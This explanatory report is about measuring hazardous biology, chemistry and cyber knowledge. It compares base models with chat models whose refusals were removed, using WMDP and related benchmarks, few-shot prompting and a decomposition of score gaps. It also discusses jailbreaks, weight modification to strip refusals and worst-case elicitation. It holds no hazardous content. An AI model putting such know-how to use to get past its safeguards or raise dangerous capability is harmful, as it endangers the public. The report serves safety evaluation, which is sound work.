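# Base models versus de-aligned chat models on hazardous-knowledge questions

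## What is compared, and why

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers build one in two phases. During pretraining, the network processes trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages, scientific papers and code, and the training process adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network, so that it predicts each next token better. The result is the base model. During post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, holds a conversation and declines certain requests. The result is the chat model, the version most people have used.

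Some of the text used to pretrain language models covers biology, chemistry and computer security that could help an attacker as well as a researcher. Evaluators have two obvious ways to measure how much of this dual-use knowledge someone could extract. They can prompt the base model, which nobody has trained to refuse, with a few solved examples, or they can test the chat model after someone has changed its weights so that it no longer refuses. Both models come from the same pretrained network, but they may score differently on a test such as WMDP, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions in those three fields, and the difference can be hard to interpret.

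### From pretraining to release

The Olmo 3 models are a convenient illustration because the Allen Institute for AI published their whole development path. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of training that produce Olmo 3 Base. The model is first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. A "midtraining" stage then uses 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and general-knowledge question answering. A shorter last stage trains the model to handle long documents.

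Post-training then adds up to three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for good answers, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. The Olmo team made several models from one base model this way. Think writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9, on a cluster of 1,024 processors.

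Pretraining and post-training are no longer clearly separate. The Olmo team put instruction data and reasoning traces into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. A base model trained this way has already been trained on some of what post-training teaches, so comparing it with its chat version will show a smaller effect of post-training than starting from a model trained on plain web text. Outsiders also cannot always make the comparison. For example, Alibaba has not released a base version of Qwen 3 32B, which Ettinger and colleagues compare with their own model.

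### Chat, helpful-only and de-aligned models

Post-training usually includes safety training, which teaches the chat model to refuse harmful requests. This makes it harder to measure what the model could do, because a refusal and a lack of knowledge can both produce a score of zero. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), scored 0.0 on one open-ended biology test because it refused to answer.

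Developers avoid this problem internally by using a helpful-only model, which they train to help without refusing and do not release. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, use the broader term "pre-mitigation model". They note that developers may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so training may never produce a model that is helpful but does not yet refuse. In that case, developers have to build the helpful-only version separately. Bowen and colleagues also say this version should be at least about as capable as the released model in uncontroversial fields, where nothing triggers a refusal. A base model has no refusal training either, but it is unclear whether it meets that standard.

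A de-aligned model is a chat model whose weights someone has changed after release so that it no longer refuses. An outsider can make one once the weights are public. A jailbreak is an input that gets an unmodified chat model to answer. The gpt-oss team's own non-refusing version has features of both helpful-only and de-aligned models. It counts as helpful-only because the developer made it, but it started from a nearly finished chat model, as a de-aligned model does.

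The literature uses terms such as "base", "helpful-only" and "low-refusal" loosely. Wallace and colleagues use "base gpt-oss" to mean the ordinary chat model before they trained it further. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, call their de-aligned models "helpful-only". Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports in March 2025 and found that Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused, and that Meta described some cybersecurity tests as run "without guardrails" although the models still refused.

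### How a base model answers a question

A base model continues text, so it may follow a bare question with another question, as in an exam paper, or with a paragraph of commentary. Few-shot prompting addresses this by putting several solved examples before the question, which makes an answer in the same form the most likely continuation.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gave the usual definitions of few-shot, one-shot and zero-shot prompting. A few-shot prompt contains as many demonstrations as fit, typically 10 to 100 at the time. A one-shot prompt contains a single demonstration, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction in words. The model's weights are the same in all three settings, but its score can differ considerably. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples,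 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many, a gain of nearly seven points from changing only the prompt.

A harmless few-shot prompt, with two solved examples, could look like this:

```
The following are multiple-choice science questions with answers.

Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus   B. Mercury   C. Mars   D. Earth
Answer: B

Which gas makes up most of the air?
A. Oxygen   B. Argon   C. Nitrogen   D. Carbon dioxide
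Answer: C

At what temperature does water boil at sea level?
A. 50 °C   B. 100 °C   C. 150 °C   D. 200 °C
Answer:
```

This is a completion prompt, a piece of unfinished text. The two solved questions show the base model that a single letter comes next. If the pattern is clear and the fact is in the weights, the model continues with "B".

A chat model needs no solved examples to answer the same question. The software puts the boiling-point question and its four options inside a template, with special markers to open and close the user's turn and another to open the assistant's turn, where the model begins to write. Post-training has taught the model to answer there. It might write that water boils at 100 °C at sea level, so the answer is B, and perhaps add a sentence about air pressure.

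The chat model can also take the completion prompt, since that is only text. But a base model that has never seen the chat markers is unlikely to treat them as the start of a conversation, so its score in chat format is a poor measure of its knowledge. A fair comparison has to account for this difference.

### Does post-training add competence?

One influential view, which Laubrock traces to the "superficial alignment hypothesis" of Zhou and colleagues (2023), is that a model learns what it knows during pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it the format and style of its responses. If that is true of hazardous knowledge, the base model already has all of the competence, and a good few-shot prompt should bring it out. But if post-training adds competence, for example by teaching the model to reason through several steps or to use tools, testing the base model understates the risk.

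An intermediate possibility, which I think causes most of the confusion, is that post-training adds no facts but makes the existing ones much easier to get at. The model would then be more useful to the person using it, even though it stored the same facts as before.

Three groups need to know which of these holds. The first is developers who publish base weights, because doing so also lets others post-train the model. Olmo's post-training took nine days, against 47 for pretraining. Wallace and colleagues likewise assumed an adversary who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had the resources for a good deal of additional post-training. If post-training adds competence, these developers should test what the base model can do after it, because a few-shot score of the published model would not measure that gain.

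Developers who release only a chat model have to choose which version to test. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, observed that makers of open-weight models typically tested only the safety-trained version before release. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that this is not enough for open weights, and that testing should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Building a modified version for testing takes work, whereas the base model is available as soon as pretraining ends, weeks before the chat model exists. If the base model's score were a reliable stand-in for the modified version's, developers could get an early estimate with little extra work.

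Regulators receive the results last and see only the scores, which matter a great deal for open-weight models. Bowen and colleagues argue that if a model without safeguards shows dangerous capabilities, releasing its weights is clearly unsafe, however well the released version refuses. A score that is a few points too low could therefore change a decision.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also leaves this point unsettled. Its safety and security chapter applies, according to the Commission, only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories commit to light evaluations at trigger points during development, and the end of pretraining would be a natural one. For the full assessment, they commit to giving evaluation teams, as appropriate, the version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as a helpful-only model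 if one exists. A base model might qualify under a literal reading. But signatories also commit to minimising the risk of under-elicitation and to using state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning the methods evaluators use to get a model's best performance. Testing a base model with a handful of examples could meet the commitment on model version but not the one on elicitation.

### Splitting the gap

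The raw comparison is between the de-aligned model in chat format and the base model with a few-shot prompt. Two things differ between them at once, the weights and the format, and the weights differ for two reasons: post-training, and whatever someone did afterwards to remove the refusals. Two extra measurements, both on the ordinary chat model, separate these. With every score a percentage of correct answers, let

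- D be the de-aligned model in chat format,
- C the chat model in chat format,
- F the chat model with the few-shot completion prompt,
- B the base model with that same few-shot prompt.

Then

D − B = (D − C) + (C − F) + (F − B)

C and F each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and the equation holds for any values. The first bracket is the removal effect, which is the change from removing the refusals while keeping the format fixed. The second is the format effect, which is the difference between asking the same chat model in two formats. The third is the weights effect, which is the difference between the network before and after post-training when given the same prompt.

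Here is the sum with invented scores, which come from no experiment:

| Model | Prompt | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (B) | Few-shot | 64 |
| Chat model (F) | Few-shot | 62 |
| Chat model (C) | Chat format | 66 |
| De-aligned model (D) | Chat format | 65 |

The gap of 65 − 64 = +1 is the sum of −1 for removal, +4 for format and −2 for weights. With the same prompt, the chat model does worse than the base model it came from, but the chat format more than makes up for this loss. From the two scores alone, post-training would seem to have made almost no difference.

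The same +1 gap could come from a very different model. Suppose the scores, again invented, were 64 for the base model, 70 for the chat model few-shot, 71 in chat format and 65 after de-alignment. Post-training then added 6 points, the chat format added 1, and a clumsy removal of refusals took away 6. A more careful removal might leave a model that scores close to 71, so anyone reassured by the +1 gap would have underestimated the danger by about six points.

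Earlier work outside hazardous knowledge has also separated format from weights. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints that share one base model, and retests the three Think checkpoints with their written-out reasoning suppressed. As with the format effect, the weights stay fixed and only the form of the output changes. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) give base and post-trained models the same prompt, with two true and two false statements as solved examples, so any difference between the models must come from the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues' "safety gap" is closest to the removal effect. It compares a chat model with its de-aligned version, without the base model, and multiplies accuracy by the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests a model answers.

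The format effect combines several changes, since a different format can also change how much the model writes before giving its answer and how the evaluator extracts that answer. It also can't be cleanly separated from the effect of the weights. Laubrock cites work suggesting that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at the chat template's markers. A few-shot completion prompt has no such markers, so it may leave part of post-training unused. The weights effect is measured under that prompt, so it may be smaller than the full effect of post-training.

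The order of the steps also matters. In the table, removing refusals lowered the chat-format score by one point, from 66 to 65. If the de-aligned model scored 63 with the few-shot prompt, removing refusals would have raised the few-shot score by one point, from 62 to 63. Both figures would be correct, so a study that reports the effect of removing refusals should say which format it used.

Refusals can account for most or all of the removal effect. On the open-ended biology test where gpt-oss scored 0.0, a version that answers the questions will show a large gain that doesn't reflect new competence. Dombrowski and colleagues note that models rarely refuse WMDP questions, because most of the questions are benign. On a test like that, a negative removal effect is fair evidence that the removal damaged the model.

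The comparison assumes equal effort on every row of the table. If a team spends a month tuning prompts for the de-aligned model and an afternoon on the base model, the equation will still balance, but one of its three terms will include the effect of the extra tuning as though post-training or the format had caused it.

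## Hazardous-knowledge tests and what their scores mean

A gap of one or two points between a base model and a de-aligned model means little unless the test can detect differences that small and measures knowledge relevant to misuse. Safeguard researchers often rely on WMDP, which only partly meets both conditions.

### WMDP

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted a public test because developers kept their own hazard evaluations private and focused them on a few specific scenarios. A consortium of academics and technical consultants worked out how a language model might help at each stage of a biological, chemical or computer attack, then wrote four-option questions about what an attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the set cost more than $200,000 to make. The first version had 4,157 questions.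 The conference edition of the paper introduced the released version, which has 3,668: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

Publishing a test of truly dangerous knowledge would spread that knowledge, so Li and colleagues draw their questions from the specialist knowledge between harmless general science and plainly hazardous instructions for building a weapon. Each question covers something that leads up to the dangerous material, borders on it or forms one component of it. Domain experts removed questions they considered sensitive, two more experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers checked the set against US export controls. Most of the remaining questions are harmless in themselves.

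Li and colleagues had removed 122 biology questions from WMDP as too sensitive, and they used these private questions to check whether the public ones are a good proxy for more sensitive material. Two chat models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on both sets. The paper's tables label these unmodified chat models "base". The scores on the two sets still matched after an "unlearning" method, which alters the weights to erase hazardous knowledge, pushed both models close to chance. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive ones of the same kind. But the private questions were also multiple-choice, so the check doesn't show whether WMDP is a good proxy for harder tasks, such as planning an experiment.

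According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps a weapon requires.

Each question has four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. Li and colleagues use likelihood scoring, which takes the letter from A to D that the model gives the highest probability as its answer. This produces an answer to every question, even from a model that would have refused in conversation.

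Chance also makes the scores of models that know a lot less precise. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scores 86.3% in biology and 73.3% in chemistry, with 95% confidence intervals of ±1.9 and ±4.3 points. On either question set, an evaluator would struggle to tell a one-point gap between two models from chance.

Scores on the biology questions are also nearing the maximum. On the first version of the test, GPT-4 scored 81.6% in biology, against 59.7% in chemistry and 51.8% in cybersecurity. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.9% in biology for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 8 points lower in biology but 28 points lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models of quite different ability can therefore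 get similar scores on WMDP biology.

### Answering without the question

A model can answer some WMDP questions without reading them. Here is a harmless illustration, with the question left out:

```
A. Because of the Moon
B. Because the Earth's axis is tilted, so each half of the planet
   gets more direct sunlight for part of the year
C. Because of the wind
D. Because of volcanoes
```

Even without the question, which was why we have seasons, B stands out because it is the longest and most careful option. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP biology.

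Three language models then received only the answer options, without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right one 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its score.

All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed these and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset. The filter probably removes some sound questions as well. Three models guessing independently would all be right on one question in 64, or about 20 of the 1,273. A model can also sometimes use its knowledge of biology to recognise the only true statement among four. Losing these sound questions may explain part of the drop in scores on the robust subset.

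The cloze version takes the options out of the prompt altogether. The evaluator presents the question followed by one candidate answer, records the probability the model assigns to that answer's text, and repeats this for the other three. For an answer made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the score is the average log-probability per token:

score = (1/n) × [log p(t₁ | question) + … + log p(tₙ | question, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

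The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n matters because every extra token lowers the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-token answer has probability 0.4 and the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The natural logarithms sum to −0.92 for the short answer and −1.02 for the long one, so the short answer has the higher total. Per token, the scores are −0.92 and −0.34, so the long answer scores higher.

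O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those offering "all of the above", which leaves 1,076. They ran several small open models on each version of the test, including an unfiltered model of their own:

| Model | All 1,273 | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions | 1,076 cloze questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
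| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 86.7 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 66.4 | 87.7 | 56.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0 | 79.5 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.9 | 85.7 | 53.7 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 46% on the cloze version, 26 points below its score on the full set. That 46% is not the share of the material it knows, because the cloze version also stops the model from comparing options, which a person taking the test would do. Full-set scores, in contrast, overstate knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered dual-use biology out of their models' training text, the models still scored about 40% on the full set but close to chance on the cloze version.

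The choice of test version can also decide whether a base model or its chat version scores higher. OLMo 2 7B scores 0.9 points higher than its instruct version on the full set and 1.8 points higher on the robust questions, but 2.4 points lower on the cloze questions. Gemma's instruct version leads its base model by 2.8 points on the full set, 6.2 on the shortcut questions and only 1.3 on the robust ones, so about 70% of the apparent benefit of post-training comes from questions that other models answered without seeing them. Most of these gaps are small enough to be sampling error, but comparisons between base and chat models often rely on gaps of this size.

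### Tests that ask for more than recall

In several newer tests, a model must work out why an experiment failed or follow a long procedure. These tests are much smaller than WMDP, and some have scores from human experts for comparison.

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and experimental troubleshooting, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the test's 279 questions need images, and experts scored 21.1% on the remaining text-only questions. Opus 4.6 scored 71.9% on a text-only subset that Zhu and colleagues ran as multiple choice.

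The apparent 50-point lead over the experts compares figures from separate evaluations, and scores on such a test depend heavily on the answer format. The human baseline has also varied between versions. OpenAI used a related set of 350 virology questions with images, written by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, on which the average human scored 40%. All the models OpenAI tested in August 2025 scored higher.

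ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test from the research organisation FutureHouse, measures whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions as open-ended ones, in which the model gets a protocol with a serious error and a description of the failed result, and must explain how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took this version. Their median score was 42% and their consensus answers scored 54%, although Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% as the score of an 80th-percentile expert.

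OpenAI's best model at the time, o3, fell short of both baselines. On the multiple-choice version, Zhu and colleagues measured 68.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the models differ, the difference in their scores can't be attributed to the answer options alone, but the 68.5% still isn't comparable to the experts' 54%.

CloningScenarios contains multiple-choice questions about long, multi-step procedures for assembling pieces of DNA. The scores Zhu and colleagues report for each model without a jailbreak are all multiples of 1/33, so their set seems to have had 33 questions, each worth about 3 percentage points. Opus 4.6 scored 97.0% at its maximum thinking setting, which would be 32 of the 33 correct.

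Public tests also stop being a reliable measure of a model once it has been trained on them. When Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology, they trained it on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and on CloningScenarios, so those sets were useless for judging the result. Partly for this reason, they built TroubleshootingBench from protocols that aren't available online. Scientists with PhDs recorded procedures they had carried out themselves in the laboratory, then wrote three short-answer questions for each by introducing an error and describing what would go wrong.

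The team received more than 100 protocols and kept 52, for a total of 156 questions. Twelve other experts answered one question per protocol to set a baseline, and Wallace and colleagues treat the 80th percentile of the experts' scores as the threshold to watch. On the same 52 questions, both the original and the further-trained gpt-oss scored significantly higher than the other open-weight models.

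Gryphon Free Response, which the released gpt-oss refused to answer, is the most openly harmful of these tests. It asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and another language model grades them against detailed rubrics for each question. Wallace and colleagues put the expert baseline at roughly 20%, and their further-trained gpt-oss exceeded it. A base model's score would depend on its ability to write a long, organised answer as well as on its knowledge.

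### How much reasoning helps

Zhu and colleagues provide a way to order most of these tests. They gave six configurations of Claude models the same questions under ten prompts. One prompt asked for the answer immediately, and most of the others had the model reason or analyse the question before answering. The difference between the best prompt and the immediate answer is what they call the reasoning gap. The table shows averages over the six configurations, without any jailbreak, and the last column is calculated from the others:

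| Test | Immediate answer | Best prompt | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 85.8 | 86.9 | 1.1 | 8% |
| ProtocolQA | 56.6 | 63.4 | 6.8 | 16% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text) | 56.2 | 63.7 | 7.5 | 17% |
| CloningScenarios | 55.6 | 72.7 | 17.2 | 39% |
| GPQA Diamond | 53.7 | 78.5 | 24.7 | 53% |

Immediate answers on WMDP biology were already 86% correct, so a gain of 25 points was impossible. The last column accounts for this by giving the share of errors that reasoning removes, and the order stays the same. Reasoning removes about one in twelve errors on WMDP biology and more than half on GPQA Diamond.

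The size of each gain is less certain than the order. The gain can never be negative because the immediate-answer prompt is one of the ten. Each gain also uses the best of ten prompts, so part of it can come from luck rather than reasoning. Luck matters most on tests with few questions. On CloningScenarios the average gain is about six questions, and some of those may be luck. ProtocolQA and the virology test are too close to rank. Zhu and colleagues also caution that the five tests differ in subject, question length and answer format, so the differences in gain may not come from reasoning alone.

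Stronger models gained more. On CloningScenarios, the gain was 15 points for Haiku 4.5 and 33 for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, while on WMDP biology it rose from zero to about 3 points. If that trend holds, the choice of test will matter more for later models.

A comparison between a base model and a de-aligned chat model could easily come out differently at the two ends of this scale. On WMDP, models score almost as well answering immediately as they do after pages of reasoning, so a few-shot prompt that asks only for a letter lowers the base model's score only slightly. The remaining gap would mostly reflect the prompt format, the damage from removing refusals, and any facts that post-training added or lost, and it could favor either model.

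On GPQA Diamond, the chat model can gain about 25 points by reasoning before it answers, but the base model can't do this when the prompt asks for a bare letter. Solved examples with written-out reasoning might recover part of that gain, especially for a base model like Olmo 3, whose pretraining included reasoning traces. Zhu and colleagues tested only chat models, so their figures don't show how much a base model would recover. If the two models score the same on WMDP, an evaluator still learns little about how they would compare on CloningScenarios.

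### From test scores to laboratory work

All of these tests measure text answers, but causing biological harm also requires laboratory work. Critics of knowledge testing often argue that materials, equipment and practical skill are the real obstacles. Li and colleagues reply that automation and outsourcing may shrink those obstacles, and that some knowledge helps people get past them.

A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work, giving some of its 153 participants access to models and the others only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% in the internet-only group. The models dated from mid-2025, about when OpenAI found that every model it tested beat the average human on written virology troubleshooting questions, but access to them did not increase the share of novices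 who completed the tasks.

The result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the two groups were of nearly equal size, the percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with a model to 6 points better, so the trial could not rule out that model help nearly doubled the completion rate. The comparison group could also search the web, which already holds much of what these tests cover. The participants were novices, who may fail because they lack lab practice. A trained biologist missing one piece of specialist knowledge might benefit much more from the same model.

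## What post-training does to knowledge learned in pretraining

In a 2023 paper about a model called LIMA, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that post-training mainly teaches style. If they are right, the weights effect, F − B, should be about zero on a test of recall. A positive effect would suggest that post-training added facts or made stored ones easier to reach, while a negative effect would suggest a loss.

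The early evidence concerned behaviour. Laubrock cites work from 2023 in which a few well-chosen examples or a suitable prompt got a base model to behave much like a fully post-trained one. This shows that it takes little to produce an assistant's manner, but not whether the assistant can still recall everything the base model could. Answering that requires examining both models' internals or comparing their answers on the same facts.

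### Where models store facts

A language model processes a prompt in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for every token. If overwriting one hidden state changes the model's answer, the answer depended on information in that state. Du and colleagues used this method, called activation patching, to find where Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B store simple facts.

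They start with two statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The model sees four solved examples, then one of the statements, and has to continue with TRUE or FALSE. The experiment takes three runs:

1. The model processes the true statement, and the researchers save its hidden state at every layer and token.
2. The model processes the false statement, and they save those hidden states too.
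3. The model processes the false statement again, but this time they overwrite a single hidden state with the one saved from the true statement at the same layer and position.

After the third run, Du and colleagues compute log[P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)], which is positive when the model gives TRUE the higher probability. As an invented example, suppose the model first gives TRUE a probability of 0.1 and FALSE 0.9, so the value is −2.2. If overwriting one state near the word "Seattle" changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the value becomes +1.4, and that state evidently holds information about which city is in France. They repeat the third run for every layer and position and average the results over many pairs of statements to map which states affect the answer. The influential positions are the subject, the object and the last token of the prompt.

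The maps of the base and chat models look almost the same, with a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements in both model families. For Llama, the correlation was 0.998 even on the set of facts that Du and colleagues took from a dataset used in post-training. These figures overstate the agreement a little because the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, which hides small differences. At some places, the two maps still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

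Du and colleagues then moved hidden states between the two models. A state from the base model almost always worked in the chat model, meaning that it pushed the answer from FALSE towards TRUE, but a state from the chat model often failed in the base model. The chat model can therefore still use the base model's representation of a fact, but post-training has also produced new representations that the base model can't use. The team showed these results as heat maps rather than success rates, so "almost always" and "often" are imprecise.

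A second test supports the same conclusion. For each model, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones, which gives a direction that separates the two. A classifier built from the base Llama model's direction sorted the chat model's hidden states about as well as one built from the chat model's own direction. Their accuracies differed by less than 4 points on all six sets of statements, and the base model's classifier was more accurate on three.

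All this supports the hypothesis for the facts Du and colleagues tested, but those facts were easy: which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger, what a Spanish word means. The model also only had to judge statements it was given. A chat model could pass this test and still fail to produce a less familiar fact on its own.

### From stored information to answers

A chat model might keep every fact and still answer worse if post-training changed how the network turns its hidden states into an answer. Laubrock tested this in six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions by comparing the models' answers with the results of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states. If a probe can tell two kinds of input apart, the network contains the information that distinguishes them, whatever the model answers.

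The main task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI system. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Post-training made the answers worse on average. Laubrock measured this with d′, the distance in standard deviations between a judge's evidence for two classes, which fell by 0.34.

The other task used statements with and without a negation, such as "The city of Paris is not in Italy". Probes classified these statements as true or false with scores at or near the maximum in every model, base or post-trained. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers.

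So post-training damaged a judgment in one case and repaired one in the other, while the information was in the network throughout. Such a change can take little training. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a fine-tuning dataset. The extra examples improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages, where the model tended to call human texts AI-written and AI texts human.

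The authorship task is an imperfect stand-in for hazardous-knowledge questions because the text contains everything the model needs, whereas a WMDP question requires facts from memory. The negated statements are a closer match, since the model has to know facts such as where Paris is. They also suggest that a change in weights can raise or lower a knowledge-test score by several points without changing the facts the model stores. Laubrock considers the findings about representations largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, but notes that the answers can change considerably.

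### Recall after instruction tuning

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, found a much larger loss while preparing an entry for a competition. The rules allowed one model of up to 32 billion parameters, which had to supply facts from memory, without web search or fine-tuning. To choose a model, they asked several candidates for the area of 100 places, trying several wordings, such as "The area of X is", and sampling 8 to 12 answers for each place. They counted a place as correct if the model's most frequent answer was within 5% of the true figure.

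Four model families had both a base and a chat version. The table gives the percentage of places each version got right. The last two columns show the format and weights effects, calculated from the other columns. There is no removal effect because nobody removed any refusals.

| Model family | Base, completion (B) | Chat model, completion (F) | Chat model, chat format (C) | Format effect (C − F) | Weights effect (F − B) |
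|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88 | 58 | 59 | +1 | −30 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72 | 32 | 37 | +5 | −40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 64 | 64 | 0 | −8 |
| Mistral Nemo | 71 | 66 | 63 | −3 | −5 |

Gemma 3 27B falls from 88 as a base model to 59 as a chat model in chat format. Almost all of this loss comes from changes to the weights rather than from the chat format, because the chat model does just as badly with a completion prompt. Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Nemo each lose 8 points between the base model and the chat model in chat format. Gemma 2 27B is the same size as Gemma 3 27B, which suggests that the loss depends on how the developer tuned the model rather than on its size.

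Khalil and Mourad also measured how often the correct answer appeared in any of the samples, even if the model gave another answer more often. This share fell from 95% in the base model to 69% in the chat model for Gemma 3 27B, and from 84% to 47% for Gemma 3 12B. It fell much less for the other two families, from 82% to 77% for Gemma 2 27B and from 90% to 87% for Mistral Nemo. In those two, the chat model still produces the right answer at least once on about as many questions as the base model, but the right answer is less reliably its most frequent one.

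The two researchers conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 27B forgot facts, but their data don't establish this. Suppose a chat model gives the right area 2% of the time. A set of twelve samples would include that answer only 22% of the time, so the fact would usually look lost even though the model can still produce it. Post-training may make this mistake more likely by concentrating probability on fewer answers, since Du and colleagues cite evidence that chat models are overconfident compared with their base models.

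People can train open-weight models further, so it matters whether the facts are gone or only hard to reach. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, argued that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around existing capabilities and that a little more training can bring a hidden capability back. If the knowledge Gemma 3 lost is hidden in this way, later training could restore it. Du and colleagues traced facts only in Llama and Mistral models, so their results can't show whether this is true of Gemma 3.

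The loss was smaller in the full competition, which covered six kinds of fact and 475 questions and scored each entry from 0 to 1. Khalil and Mourad ran the same system with base and with chat weights, changing only the weights. The chat weights scored 0.085 lower for both Gemma 3 models, 0.016 lower for Mistral Nemo and the same for Gemma 2 27B. This comparison gives the better estimate of how much tuning lowers scores in practice, because the full system draws at least 64 samples per question and answers more than one kind of question.

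The 100-place probe has other weaknesses. The researchers scored each model with its best wording, chosen on the same 100 places, which inflates the scores, especially for models that are sensitive to wording. An 8-point gap on 100 questions is also within sampling error. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about ±13 points, although the real interval is probably narrower because both models answered the same questions. Sampling error can't explain the 30- and 40-point losses, but they come from two models of a single generation.

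The facts were also harmless geography. On hazardous-knowledge questions, the only comparable result for Gemma 3 goes in the other direction. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the instruct version of Gemma 3 4B scored slightly above its base model on both the full and the cloze versions of WMDP biology. This may be partly because the model is much smaller than the two that lost recall. The kind of question probably matters too. Both versions of WMDP supply the correct answer and test whether the model prefers it to three wrong ones, whereas Khalil and Mourad's models had to produce a number themselves. A loss of recall could therefore leave WMDP scores unchanged and still affect someone who asks the model an open question.

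### Knowledge missing from pretraining

If post-training adds few facts, a model that never saw a subject in pretraining should still lack knowledge of it after later training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on text with dual-use biology removed. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more specialist and instructional material. The team skipped formal instruction tuning, so these are base models in this report's sense.

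The filter has two stages. The first flags any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist that a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training text passes this stage. A small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents can then separate the flagged documents that are about the subject from those that only mention a word like "pathogen". The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

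O'Brien and colleagues compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter skips the classifier and drops every document the blocklist catches. It removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the second. The weak filter does the same in the main phase but uses the classifier in the second, where it removed 5.0%. Filtered models trained slightly longer on the remaining text so that every model processed the same number of tokens.

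The filter pushed scores on the cloze version of WMDP biology down to about chance but did no measurable harm to general knowledge, commonsense reasoning or reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues also gave the models 16 solved biology questions before each test question, but this didn't recover the missing knowledge on the cloze questions.

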